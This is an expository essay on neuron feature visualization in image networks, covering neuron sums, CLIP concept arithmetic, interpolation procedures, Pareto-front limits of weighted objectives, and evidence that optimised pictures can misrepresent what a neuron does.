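*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) reports that the "or" problem is common in practice. The experiment used the output neurons of an ImageNet classifier, each representing one class of object. Adding two activations often let one neuron dominate the search. For example, if the bell pepper neuron is easier to activate than the candle neuron, the picture shows only bell peppers.

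The solution was to penalise any gap between the two activations h₁ and h₂, by maximising

h₁ + h₂ − γ|h₁ − h₂|

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. (The full formula also has a term that keeps the image plausible.) If γ is 1, this equals exactly twice the lower activation. The image with activations of 50 and 0 now scores 0, and the one with 24 and 24 scores 48. The penalty turns "or" into "and", but the result is no longer a direction in activation space, because a direction gives each neuron a fixed weight.

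The balanced pictures varied a lot. A goldfish plus a brambling, a kind of finch, gave a red brambling. A gazelle plus a brambling gave a bird with horns, and a dining table plus a brambling gave a bird sitting on a table. An American lobster plus candles gave people eating lobster, which is hard to predict from the two labels but makes sense afterwards. The paper's explanation is that activating a second neuron can bring out a side of the first that its own pictures don't show. This makes sums useful for exploring what a neuron responds to, even when they don't combine meanings predictably. Some of the pictures' coherence may also have come from the image generator, a separate network that had learned to produce realistic pictures.

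### How compatible are two neurons?

The optimiser produces a score as well as a picture. Lucid, the open-source library released with *Feature Visualization*, prints the score each picture reaches. The *Native Objectives* documentation page for Lucent, a PyTorch version of Lucid, defines the standard score as the neuron's activation averaged over every position in the image.

In one published run, a neuron labelled "large fluffy" reached about 791 when optimised alone, and a neuron labelled "art" reached about 1,147. A picture optimised for their sum reached 1,273, about 66% of the 1,938 (791 + 1,147) that a single picture ideal for both neurons would reach. The sum can never exceed 1,938 because no picture can push either neuron above its own maximum.

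That overstates how compatible the two neurons are. A picture ideal for the art neuron that left the fluffy neuron at zero would score 1,147, which is 59% of the ceiling. If the two textures were side by side, with the art texture filling a fraction p of the picture and neither texture activating the other neuron, the sum would be roughly 1,147p + 791(1 − p), which is never more than 1,147. The additional 126 therefore suggests that at least part of the picture activates both neurons at once.

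The scores also set a minimum for each neuron's activation. The art neuron can contribute at most 1,147 of the 1,273, so the fluffy neuron must contribute at least 126, or 16% of its maximum. By the same reasoning, the art neuron must contribute at least 482, or 42% of its maximum. The total doesn't show whether the fluffy neuron is at 126 and the art neuron at its maximum, the fluffy neuron is at its maximum and the art neuron at 482, or the split is somewhere in between. The pictures at the two extremes would probably look very different.

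Another published run combined the art neuron with a different neuron from its own layer:

| Pair | First alone | Second alone | Sum | Share of ceiling | Least the weaker neuron can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large fluffy + art | 791 | 1,147 | 1,273 | 66% | 16% of its maximum |
| Art + another neuron | 1,151 | 1,785 | 2,312 | 79% | 46% of its maximum |

The second pair is more compatible by this measure, though these "maxima" are only the best scores the optimiser found in 512 steps under particular constraints. The art neuron's score barely changed between the two runs, but it rose to 2,420 when the picture no longer had to withstand small shifts and rotations. The fluffy and art neurons are also in neighbouring layers, so their sum isn't a direction in either layer's activation space.

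We would learn little about meaning even from a perfect compatibility score. Two neurons that both detect fur could score close to 100% because they respond to the same thing, and adding them would create nothing new. The black and white mosaic is interesting because its two neurons seem to respond to different properties that one image can have together, but the score can't distinguish this case from the fur example.

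### What a fair test would need

For a test comparable to the word2vec analogy test, researchers would draw many pairs of neurons at random and write down what each pair's sum should respond to before seeing any results. They would then rank natural images by their score along the summed direction, and raters would judge whether the top images fit that pair's prediction better than another pair's.

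Natural images matter because the optimiser can build a picture to suit almost any target, while a collection of photographs may not contain a good match. They also help people predict what a neuron responds to. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), participants who had seen natural examples could tell which of two new images would strongly activate a neuron 92% of the time, well above their accuracy with optimised examples. But a sensible combination of neurons may fail only because the collection has no pictures of it.

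Klindt and colleagues came closest to this test. They took every pair of neurons in an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, which makes 32,640 pairs for the layer's 256 neurons. They rescaled each neuron's activations to the same mean and spread, so that a neuron with large numbers wouldn't automatically dominate, and added the two. They then applied their top-five similarity score to the sum and compared the result with the score of the better neuron:

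synergy = score(a + b) − max[score(a), score(b)]

Most pairs had negative synergy, so adding the neurons usually made the top images less coherent. A "good fraction" had positive synergy, including some pairs whose activations were uncorrelated. Neurons that were already coherent benefited least, presumably because adding another neuron only diluted them.

This is good evidence against the idea that neuron sums are meaningful in general, but weaker evidence that the positive cases combine the meanings of their parts. The synergy score measures whether the top images resemble one another, not whether they match a prediction, so it could be high even if the top images for "black and white" plus "mosaic" were all green fields. With more than 32,000 pairs and only five images per score, some sums would also score higher than both of their neurons by chance.

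In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) did arithmetic on learned concept vectors instead of single neurons, and the answers could be checked. For each of 682 concepts, they learned how to weight the neurons in a layer of AlexNet so that the weighted sum marked where the concept appeared in an image. The weights form a vector, and vectors for different concepts can be compared like word vectors. The concept nearest to grass + blue − green was sky, a sensible answer.

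But sky was not very near the result. Their cosine similarity was 0.17, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, so they were about 80 degrees apart. By comparison, dog and its nearest concept, cat, had a similarity of 0.81. With 256 neurons, the best match among 682 random directions would typically reach about 0.2, so 0.17 doesn't show that the arithmetic landed near sky. It is still encouraging that sky came first out of so many concepts. Person − torso gave foot (0.12) and hand (0.10), with grass and mountain pass close behind at 0.09. Fong and Vedaldi show four such calculations and give no success rate.

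More recent work has done similar arithmetic on CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. OpenAI trained CLIP's image and text networks together so that an image and its caption get a high matching score. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) describes taking a learned direction for a group of one kind of thing, subtracting the direction for that kind of thing, and adding a direction for birds. The natural images that scored highest along the resulting direction showed groups of birds. The expected result was clear and the test used natural images, but this is only one analogy.

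*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) tests something closer to a visual version of adding word vectors. It compares the vector for a scene containing two objects, such as a red cube and a blue sphere, with the sum of the two objects' vectors, each averaged over scenes that contain that object. The sums fit only approximately, and the pattern was clearer for text than for CLIP's image vectors. If scenes were exact sums of their objects, and objects exact sums of their colour and shape, a red cube with a blue sphere would have the same vector as a blue cube with a red sphere, because both scenes would add the same four vectors.

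Some additivity seems useful. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) reports that linear probes do better on combinations of concepts not seen in training when a model's image vectors are closer to a sum of separate factors. This is a correlation across models, so it doesn't show that additivity causes the improvement.

### Concepts as sums of CLIP neurons

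CLIP also provides a way to choose which neurons to add without looking at pictures first. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image network. Many respond to a subject in several forms. A Spider-Man neuron, for example, responds to photographs of the costumed character, comic drawings and images of the word "spider".

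Goh and colleagues approximate the match between an image and a text as

match ≈ xᵀWt

where x holds the activations of the image neurons, t is the text's vector and W is a fixed matrix. (They also divide by the lengths of the two vectors.) For a given text, Wt is a list of weights, one for each image neuron, so every phrase defines a direction in the image network's activation space. The formula simplifies CLIP's final attention layer, which combines the positions in the image and isn't linear in general.

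They first trained a sparse linear probe to recognise the ImageNet classes using an average of only three neurons per class. The correct class was among the probe's top five guesses 56.4% of the time, which is poor for a modern classifier but far above the 0.5% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes. This gives a success rate for small weighted sums of neurons, which the 2017 article lacked. But the probe learned its weights from labelled images, so the result shows that useful sums exist without showing that anyone could predict them from the neurons' meanings.

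Emotions gave the most striking sums. Goh and colleagues wrote prompts such as "I am feeling bored", calculated each prompt's weights on the image neurons, and searched for the few neurons that best distinguished one emotion from the others. They reported these equations, among others:

- Bored = relaxed + grumpy
- Jealous = success + grumpy
- Surprised = celebration + shock
- Intimate = soft smile + heart − sick

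To check the equations, they took the top neuron in each one, raised its activation on a blank image, and confirmed that the match with the emotion word increased. This is better evidence than looking at pictures because it shows that the neuron affects the output. But it tests one term at a time, not the sum.

The equations are also easier to interpret when we already know the answer. Success + grumpy makes sense as "jealous", but someone who saw only the sum might guess "overworked". Goh and colleagues removed some neurons by hand, which made the equations tidier. The equations for other emotions included neurons that reflect associations instead of meanings. "Powerful" included a lightning neuron, "embarrassed" included one for the years 2000 to 2012, and "confident" included one that detects overweight people.

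Neuron names also simplify what the neurons do. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024) breaks each neuron's effect on the output into a sum of a few text directions, and finds that many neurons affect images of several different concepts. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) splits a neuron's effect by the attention heads that pass it on, which are parallel parts of CLIP's final layer. The resulting pieces often have narrower meanings than the whole neuron, such as butterfly clothing. A term like "grumpy" in an emotion equation may therefore be a combination of concepts itself.

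The comparison with word2vec is strongest for text. OpenAI described the way text concepts combine in CLIP's neurons as "almost linear", similar to word2vec. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) tested a related claim by comparing the vector for a two-word prompt with the sum of the vectors for the matching one-word prompts. The text networks of CLIP-like models came close to word2vec's cosine similarity of 0.99, while the language model BERT reached only 0.79. These scores are hard to interpret without a baseline, because prompts that share a template may be similar anyway. If every pair of prompts had a similarity of 0.8, the test would give about 0.84 even for unrelated words. Word2vec's score may also be nearly automatic, since a phrase's word2vec vector is usually computed by averaging the vectors of its words.

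Goh and colleagues also tried the king and queen arithmetic on the image network. They turned words into pictures of text, ran these through the network, and subtracted the average over many words to remove what all pictures of text have in common. King − man + woman gave queen, and some similar sums worked, but only after they excluded neurons that respond to spelling, such as a detector for "-ing". This is the closest match to the word2vec test, because each sum is a point with a nearest neighbour. They give no success rate.

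### The missing San Francisco neuron

CLIP can often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes in which neighbourhood. OpenAI's researchers noticed this with their own photographs. They looked for a San Francisco neuron but didn't find one, and they couldn't break the concept down into a simple sum such as "California" plus "city". They suggested that the information might lie along some other direction or in a more complicated shape.

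It isn't obvious why San Francisco has no neuron. Goh and colleagues estimate that about 4% of the neurons in this layer respond mainly to places, which range from the whole northern hemisphere to the US West Coast and New York. Which places get a neuron seems to depend partly on chance. Every CLIP model they examined had an Australia neuron, but some had no UK neuron and seemed to represent the UK with a Europe neuron instead. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) looks beyond single neurons and reports learned features for more places, such as Ireland and Germany, but these are countries, so they don't show whether a city like San Francisco has a feature.

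CLIP could still have a San Francisco direction even though no neat sum was found. In the approximation xᵀWt, the phrase "a photo taken in San Francisco" defines one. If CLIP recognises the city by matching photographs to such a phrase, and the approximation is good enough, photographs of San Francisco should score higher along that direction than photographs of other places. The direction may spread its weight over hundreds of neurons, so that it can't be broken down into a short list of nameable parts.

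## How is an interpolation between two neurons computed?

An interpolation starts with all the weight on one neuron and moves it to the other in steps, whereas adding two neurons gives them equal weight. The optimiser produces a new picture at each step. Google's announcement of *Feature Visualization* shows a sequence of six such pictures, which change gradually from one full of colourful swirls to one full of eyes. The first neuron seems to detect artistic patterns, and the second seems to detect lizard eyes.

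### Moving the weight

Call the two neurons' activations on an image x f_i(x) and f_j(x). For a chosen t between 0 and 1, the optimiser searches for the image that maximises

(1 − t)·f_i(x) + t·f_j(x)

The score depends only on the first neuron at t = 0 and only on the second at t = 1. Six evenly spaced frames use t = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. At t = 0.2, an image that activates the first neuron at 1,000 and the second at 500 scores 900. The optimiser optimises all the frames together by maximising the sum of their scores. Most pictures in *Feature Visualization* took 2,560 steps of Adam, a standard optimisation method.

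The published code for the example takes both neurons from the same layer of GoogLeNet, so each frame is a feature visualization of one direction in that layer's activation space. The six directions lie at about 0, 14, 34, 56, 76 and 90 degrees from the first neuron's axis, with the last lying along the second neuron's axis. Equal steps in t therefore turn the direction by unequal angles, and the largest gap is in the middle. The vector of weights (1 − t, t) also has a length below 1 except at the two ends, but this doesn't affect the result, because multiplying every image's score by the same constant doesn't change which image scores highest.

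### Keeping the eyes in place

Each frame starts from random noise, and the same objective produces a different layout every time. An eye might be at the top left of one frame and the bottom right of the next. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018), a Distill article about ways to represent an image for optimisation, explains that these layout differences obscure the smaller effects of changing the weights. The 2017 procedure used two techniques to align the frames.

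One device is to build part of every frame from the same numbers. The 2018 article gives this formula for frame k:

Pᵏ = σ(Pᵏ_unique + P_shared)

All frames share P_shared, which usually has a lower resolution. Each frame k also has its own Pᵏ_unique at full resolution. The function σ maps the result to values between 0 and 1 so that it is a valid colour.

In the published code, the frames are 128 pixels wide, and the shared part is the sum of grids that are 64, 32, 16 and 8 cells wide. The two coarsest sizes also each have a pair of grids, one for each end of the sequence, which every frame blends according to its position. This lets the rough layout change gradually from the first frame to the last.

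Sharing doesn't restrict what a frame can show, because its unique part can cancel the shared part. It changes which of many good pictures the optimiser is likely to find. The 2018 article illustrates this with two numbers, x and y, that both have to minimise

L(z) = (z² − 1)²

This function has two equally good minima, at z = 1 and z = −1. If x and y start at random and move independently, they end up with opposite signs half the time.

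Suppose x starts at 0.5 and y at −0.1. Separately, x would move up to 1 and y would move down to −1. Now add a shared part s, so that x = u + s and y = v + s. The slope of L pushes x up at a rate of 1.5 and y down at a rate of 0.4. Both pushes act on s, so it moves up at a rate of 1.1. Only the downward push acts on v, so y moves up at a rate of 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7, crosses zero and joins x at 1. The shared part makes x and y more likely to end with the same sign, even though nothing in L favours matching signs.

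The other device is a penalty for differences between neighbouring frames. The optimiser then maximises

Σₖ [(1 − tₖ)·f_i(xₖ) + tₖ·f_j(xₖ)] − λ·Σₖ D(xₖ, xₖ₊₁)

where D measures the distance between two frames' activations in a chosen layer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Feature Visualization* describes this as a small term that makes lower-layer activations similar. The published code sets λ to 0.1 and applies the penalty both in the layer below the two neurons and in their own layer. It also penalises differences between frames that are further apart, but less heavily.

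Unlike sharing, the penalty changes which picture scores best, because a frame can score higher by resembling its neighbours even if its weighted activation falls. Lucent's developers say sharing works well enough alone that the penalty may be obsolete. Both techniques make the sequence look smoother than the objective alone would, which affects what we can conclude from the smoothness.

### Mixing objectives, activations or latent vectors

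*Feature Visualization* compares the procedure to interpolation in the latent space of a generative model. Such a model turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture. The two methods can produce similar-looking sequences of pictures, but their computations are very different.

To interpolate in a latent space, we take the latent vectors of two pictures, z₀ and z₁, compute

z_t = (1 − t)·z₀ + t·z₁

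and let the model draw a picture from the result. Diffusion models, which make pictures by removing noise step by step, need some preparation. *Image Interpolation with Score-based Riemannian Metrics of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes running the process in reverse to turn two images into noisy versions, mixing those, and then removing the noise again.

Generative models learn from random vectors that nearly all have about the same length, but the midpoint of two unrelated ones is only about 71% as long. *Linear combinations of latents in generative models* (2024) cites an earlier argument that this mismatch causes poor pictures. A common remedy is to interpolate along an arc instead of a straight line, which keeps the length about constant.

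A researcher can also interpolate between activation vectors. This starts with two images, x₀ and x₁, and mixes the activations they produce in some layer:

φ_t = (1 − t)·φ(x₀) + t·φ(x₁)

Recovering an image from φ_t is the hard part, because an ordinary vision network discards information as it processes an image. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) trained separate networks to reconstruct images from activations and used them to show interpolations between two images' features. But these networks also learn what natural images tend to look like, so some of the realism in the reconstructions comes from the networks rather than the activations.

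*i-RevNet* (2018) avoids this problem with a vision network that can be run backwards exactly, so every mixture of activations corresponds to a specific image. The network recovers its input with a relative error of about three parts in a million. It misclassifies 26.7% of ImageNet images, compared with 24.7% for a standard ResNet-50. The interpolated images were noisy but mostly recognisable, and a few changes, such as 3D rotation, seemed to follow straight lines in the activation space.

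The 2017 experiment, by contrast, mixes only the two scores that the optimiser tries to raise, with no starting images or latent vectors. If a cat photograph activates two neurons at (10, 0) and a car photograph at (0, 10), the midpoint between their activation vectors is (5, 5) by definition, and every other neuron in the layer also takes the average of its two values. Mixing the objectives at t = 0.5 doesn't require the image to reach (5, 5). The optimiser can settle on any image with a high enough combined score, whatever the activations of the other neurons in the layer.

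### What the best scores must look like

Some features of an objective interpolation follow from the mathematics and would appear for any two neurons. To see them, assume that the optimiser always finds the best possible image and that there is no alignment penalty. The best attainable score at t is then

V(t) = maxₓ [(1 − t)·f_i(x) + t·f_j(x)]

For a fixed image, the expression in brackets is a straight line in t that runs from f_i(x) at t = 0 to f_j(x) at t = 1. V(t) is the height of the highest of these lines at each t. The highest of a set of straight lines always forms a convex curve, so it can't rise above the straight line between its two ends:

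V(t) ≤ (1 − t)·V(0) + t·V(1)

The middle frames score as high as the line between the ends only if a single image is best for both neurons. For every other pair, they score below that line, so a dip doesn't indicate an unusual conflict between the two neurons.

The second neuron's activation also never falls as t increases. Take two weights s < t, with best images x_s and x_t. Moving from x_s to x_t changes the first neuron's activation by a and the second's by b. Since x_s is best at s, the change can't improve the score there, and since x_t is best at t, the change can't reduce the score there:

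(1 − s)·a + s·b ≤ 0

(1 − t)·a + t·b ≥ 0

Multiplying the first line by (1 − t) and the second by (1 − s), then subtracting the first from the second, cancels the terms in a and leaves (t − s)·b ≥ 0. Since t is greater than s, b can't be negative. The same method shows that a can't be positive. So the first neuron's activation falls or stays level while the second's rises or stays level, even if the neurons are unrelated.

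### Which hybrids can appear

Engineers face the same problem when they design something with two goals, such as low cost and low weight. The designs that can't be improved on one goal without getting worse on the other form the Pareto front. One way to explore the front is to give each goal a weight, find the design with the best weighted sum, and repeat with new weights. *Multiobjective Optimization*, a textbook chapter, describes each choice of weights as a sloping line that we push across a plot of the possible designs until it just touches the front, at the best design for those weights.

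We can plot images in the same way, with f_i(x) on one axis and f_j(x) on the other. We want high activations, so we push the line up and to the right, whereas engineers usually minimise. The line can touch only the points where the set of attainable pairs bulges outwards. If the front has a dent, the line touches the points on either side of it but never the images inside. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) shows that the method finds only the two ends of a front that curves inwards all the way.

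An invented example makes this concrete. Suppose that one neuron detects cats, another detects cars, and only three images are possible. The cat image gives activations of (10, 0) and the car image gives (0, 10). The third image is a hybrid, and it gives either (4, 4) or (6, 6). The scores are:

| t | Cat (10, 0) | Car (0, 10) | Hybrid at (4, 4) | Hybrid at (6, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
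| 0.2 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 6 |

The (4, 4) hybrid is never the best image. The cat is best until t = 0.5, where it ties with the car, and after that the car is best. The sequence jumps from cat to car, even though an image exists that activates both neurons fairly well. The (6, 6) hybrid is best whenever t is between 0.4 and 0.6. Unlike (4, 4), it lies above the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10), which here means that its two activations add up to more than 10.

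An interpolation can therefore miss a hybrid that the network represents. Trying more values of t wouldn't reveal the (4, 4) hybrid, and *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about weighted sums in engineering design. But the number of frames matters for the (6, 6) hybrid. With six evenly spaced frames, this hybrid only ties with the cat at t = 0.4 and with the car at t = 0.6, so the sequence could show three cats followed by three cars. Five frames would include t = 0.5, where the hybrid clearly wins.

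Engineers can also find solutions in a dent by setting a minimum for one goal and optimising the other, instead of weighting the two. If we require a cat activation of at least 4 and then maximise the car activation, the (4, 4) hybrid is chosen over the cat image because its car activation is higher, and the car image is excluded because its cat activation is below 4. The drawback is that the minimum can be impossible to meet, as a cat activation of 11 would be in this example.

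### A cat beside a car

A picture can activate both neurons more simply, with cats in one half and cars in the other. Each neuron is then strongly active at about half the positions. Because the scores are averages over positions, the image scores about (5, 5), even if the network has no feature that combines cats with cars. Averaging also tends to make the optimiser repeat the same feature across the picture, as Lucent's documentation explains, but the optimiser can produce the half-and-half picture just as easily.

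More generally, if cats fill a fraction p of the picture and cars fill the rest, the activations are about (10p, 10(1 − p)). These points form the straight line between the cat image and the car image. Side-by-side pictures therefore fill in the dent, and the one at (5, 5) activates both neurons more strongly than the hybrid at (4, 4).

At t = 0.5, every picture on this line scores 5, whether it is all cat, all car or a mixture, so the result depends on the starting noise and the alignment devices. At any other value of t, one of the pure pictures scores highest. With exact optimisation, then, a side-by-side picture could appear only at the midpoint, and a hybrid that appears over a range of weights must score higher than the side-by-side pictures.

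Lucent has a separate objective that optimises a single position, by default the centre of the grid. Using it would make it harder to score well by putting cats on the left and cars on the right, because they would no longer each contribute half the score. However, both could still fit inside the part of the picture that affects the central position.

### How close the optimiser gets

In practice, the frames may not be the best possible images. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) describes the search as a non-convex problem, in which changing the image in small steps leads to a local maximum, an image that no small change can improve. A much better image may exist that these steps don't reach.

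This weakens the guarantees, but it also lets a real run produce images that exact optimisation would miss. De Weer and Deckers (2026), in *Mapping locally nondominated curves in multiobjective topology optimization of compliance and volume*, note that a weighted sum can reach the dented parts of a front if the optimiser stops at local optima. The (4, 4) hybrid could appear this way if the search started near it and stopped there. To check for this, a researcher could compare a frame's score with the scores of the two pure pictures at the same weight. If either pure picture scores higher, the frame is not the best image for that weight.

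The published runs show roughly how far the optimiser falls short. In separate runs of 512 steps, the art neuron reached 1,281 and the eye neuron 1,673. A five-frame sequence that used whichever of these two pictures scored higher at each weight would total about 6,005, if each picture left the other neuron at zero. Five independently optimised frames reached only 5,701 in the same number of steps. Most of this shortfall seems to come from optimising several pictures together, because the two single-neuron pictures also scored about 5% less when optimised in one batch. With twice as many steps, the five frames reached 6,234.

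More steps don't always raise the score. In a six-frame run with both alignment devices, the total score fell from 7,277 after 512 steps to 6,642 after 1,024. The optimiser keeps shifting and rotating the pictures at random, which may explain part of the drop.

Another run suggests that the art and eye neurons are more like the (6, 6) case than the (4, 4) case. It used only the shared part of the image, so all six frames were the same picture. Each neuron's weights add up to 3 over the six frames, so the total score is three times the sum of the two activations. The total was 6,464, so the sum is about 2,155. At t = 0.5, this picture scores about 1,077, while the eye picture would score only 836 if its art neuron activation were zero. On the same assumption, a side-by-side picture could score at most 836.

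Some positions in the shared picture must activate both neurons, unless the optimiser missed far better pictures for the single neurons. The shared picture may combine an artistic pattern with an eye, or ordinary eye pictures may just also activate the art neuron to some extent. Telling these explanations apart would require each neuron's activation on each picture, but the code printed only totals.

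## What does a smooth interpolation prove?

A smooth interpolation between two neurons is evidence that the directions between them are meaningful only if neurons with nothing meaningful between them would have given a rougher one. The published six-frame sequence changes gradually from swirls to eyes, but a cross-fade between two unrelated photographs is also smooth, and it is not evidence about a network.

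### Frames that match by construction

The alignment penalty makes a rough sequence unlikely for any pair of neurons. Suppose the first and last of six frames are 10 units apart in some layer's activations, and the penalty is the squared distance between neighbouring frames. A single jump from one picture to the other gives a penalty of 10² = 100, while five equal steps of 2 units give 5 × 2² = 20. Spreading the change over the whole sequence therefore improves the optimiser's objective, as long as the pictures along the way don't lose too much of their score. This holds whether or not the network has learned anything about those pictures.

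*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* explains that sharing part of the image between frames also makes aligned sequences easier to reach. So at least the smoothness of the layout comes from the procedure.

A steady fall in one neuron's activation as the other's rises is no more informative, because exact optimisation without the penalty guarantees it for any pair of neurons. Any evidence of meaning therefore has to come from the content of the middle frames.

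### Where the content comes from

*Feature Visualization* arranges the constraints on an optimised picture along a spectrum. Weak constraints, such as a penalty on noise, avoid misleading correlations but give pictures that are further from real use. Strong constraints, such as a generator trained to draw realistic images, give more natural pictures but can add things that the network under study doesn't respond to. Bladon and Bent (2026) point out in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* that a face, for example, may appear because the generator is good at faces. The 2017 interpolation didn't use a generator, so one can't have added its eyes and swirls.

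The objective in the middle of an interpolation rewards swirls and eyes together, so a picture containing both may only show that the optimiser succeeded. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) shows how a picture can gain features from the objective. It starts from a photograph instead of noise and changes it to raise a chosen activation. When the photograph showed an iguana and the target was the school bus class, the picture gained bus-like features, even though school bus was among the classes that the iguana inhibited most. A viewer could easily mistake those features for something the network had detected in the iguana.

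Selection of examples is as much a concern for interpolations as for sums of neurons, though the concern is somewhat weaker for single neurons. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* compared neurons that look especially interpretable with randomly chosen ones, and found that people predicted the responses of both groups about equally well. The comparison had only ten participants, so it could have missed a modest difference, and it didn't cover pairs of neurons.

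An interpolation also varies the weights of only two neurons in a layer that has hundreds. *Feature Visualization* acknowledges that "in reality there are hundreds of directions interacting". The optimiser can activate the others in any way that raises the score. Bladon and Bent had this problem with a model that predicts activity in regions of the human brain from a vision network's activations. They subtracted the average over the rest of the cortex from the objective because pictures optimised for one region tended to raise the predicted activity of many. Even with this correction, the picture for the visual area V3 gave a predicted activity of 0.179 in V3 and 0.251 in its neighbour, V4. The 2017 interpolation had no such correction, so a middle frame could activate some third neuron more than either of the two it is supposed to illustrate.

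### Networks with misleading visualizations

All of this assumes that an optimised picture at least shows what a single neuron responds to. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built networks for which this is false. They call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a neuron's picture without changing how the neuron responds to relevant test images.

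Their first construction takes two output neurons of GoogLeNet, F for feathers and D for donuts, and adds a small classifier E. The classifier outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an optimised picture, which is an easy distinction because optimisation starts from noise. A new neuron A then computes, in essence,

A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

where k is a very large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A equals F. During optimisation, E is 0, so the second term is zero and A equals D. The neuron responds to feathers in every photograph, but its visualization shows a donut.

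Geirhos and colleagues repeated the circuit across the whole output layer, giving each neuron the picture that belonged to another neuron 100 places away. With a small change, they made the visualizations show the Mona Lisa instead. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 69.1% to 68.7% because of errors by the classifier, which was right 99.49% of the time.

The second construction needs no classifier. Optimised pictures usually activate a neuron far more than any photograph does, so Geirhos and colleagues added a term that is zero at the activations photographs reach and dominates at higher ones. All 512 neurons in one layer of a ResNet-50 then had nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

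Nobody suspects that GoogLeNet contains a hidden circuit, so these networks prove only that a neuron's picture can misrepresent its behaviour on photographs. But the second construction relies on a gap between the activations produced by optimised pictures and those produced by photographs, and ordinary networks have that gap too. In Bladon and Bent's model, the predicted activity of the brain's face area was 0.34 for a picture optimised for that area and 0.08 for a photograph of a face. An optimised picture therefore shows what a neuron does at activations that photographs may never produce.

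### Are optimised pictures processed like photographs?

To check whether unmodified networks have a similar problem, Geirhos and colleagues tested the output neurons of the original GoogLeNet, which are convenient because each represents a known class. If the optimised picture for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons in earlier layers as cat photographs do.

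The similarity of two images was measured at each layer by ranking the layer's neurons by activation for each image and comparing the rankings. On the scale used, 1 is the average similarity of two photographs from the same class, and 0 is that of two photographs from different classes. Through the first two thirds of the layers, optimised pictures scored roughly 0 against photographs of their own class, so the optimised cat was about as similar to cat photographs as a picture of a pizza would be. The score rose in the last third.

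The comparison is slightly unfair to optimised pictures. Two photographs of cats often share a background, such as a sofa or a lawn, while an optimised picture repeats the same patterns across the whole image, so even a good depiction of a cat would probably score below 1. A score near 0 in layers that detect parts of objects is still surprisingly low. The test covered output neurons, but the interpolation used neurons inside the network, so its frames could score higher or lower.

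*Feature Accentuation* ran a similar test on its altered photographs, and they passed. They resembled photographs of the target class even more closely than those photographs resembled one another. This is partly because the method starts from a photograph and penalises early-layer activations that move away from the original's. But the result shows that optimisation doesn't have to take an image far from normal processing. An interpolation that started from photographs and used the same penalty would probably pass more easily than one that started from noise.

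### What a maximum leaves open

Even if optimisation found the images that activate a neuron most and least, knowing those images and their activations wouldn't guarantee an accurate prediction of the neuron's activation on a new image. If we guessed halfway between the two extremes, the error would be at most half the neuron's range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. No rule can even guarantee a correct answer about whether the new activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

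Two neurons can have identical visualizations and still respond differently to other images, even when the images have only two pixels. Suppose each pixel has a brightness between 0 and 1, and one neuron computes 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ while another computes 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂. Both reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are fully bright and their minimum of 0 when both are dark, so their visualizations are identical. But if only the first pixel is bright, the first neuron's activation is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1. Similarly, a middle frame with both swirls and eyes doesn't show how the mixed direction would respond to a photograph that has only one of them.

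These theorems concern guarantees, and a trained neuron may behave much better than the worst case. Experiments are needed to determine whether the pictures help in practice.

### Do the pictures help people predict a neuron's response?

*Exemplary Natural Images* tested how well people could predict which of two new photographs would strongly activate a neuron, using either optimised pictures or photographs as a guide. The first two rows of this table give the participants' accuracy, and the third comes from a later experiment on covering part of an image. Guessing would give 50% in all three rows.

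| Task | No examples | Optimised pictures | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the more activating photograph, after a full set of examples | near 50% | 82% | 92% |
| The same, after a single example | – | 65% | 73% |
| Choose which covered image activates the neuron more | 60% | 67% | 66–67% |

Optimised pictures clearly contain information about the neuron, and the theorems don't contradict this. But photographs helped participants more, and those who saw them answered correctly about 3.7 seconds faster on average. The single-example result is closer to how people read an interpolation, which shows one picture for each direction.

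*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the comparison to newer networks in a much larger experiment, with more than 130,000 responses about 767 neurons and other units from nine models. Photographs helped more than optimised pictures in every model tested with both. This was true even of a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, although its optimised pictures helped more than the ordinary ResNet-50's.

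The participants had been choosing between photographs at the two extremes of a neuron's activations. For two of the models, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel made the task slightly harder by taking the strongly activating photographs from around the 99th percentile instead of the very top, and they made a similar change to the weakly activating ones. Accuracy fell close to chance with optimised pictures and also dropped sharply with photographs, so the drop isn't only due to a weakness of optimisation.

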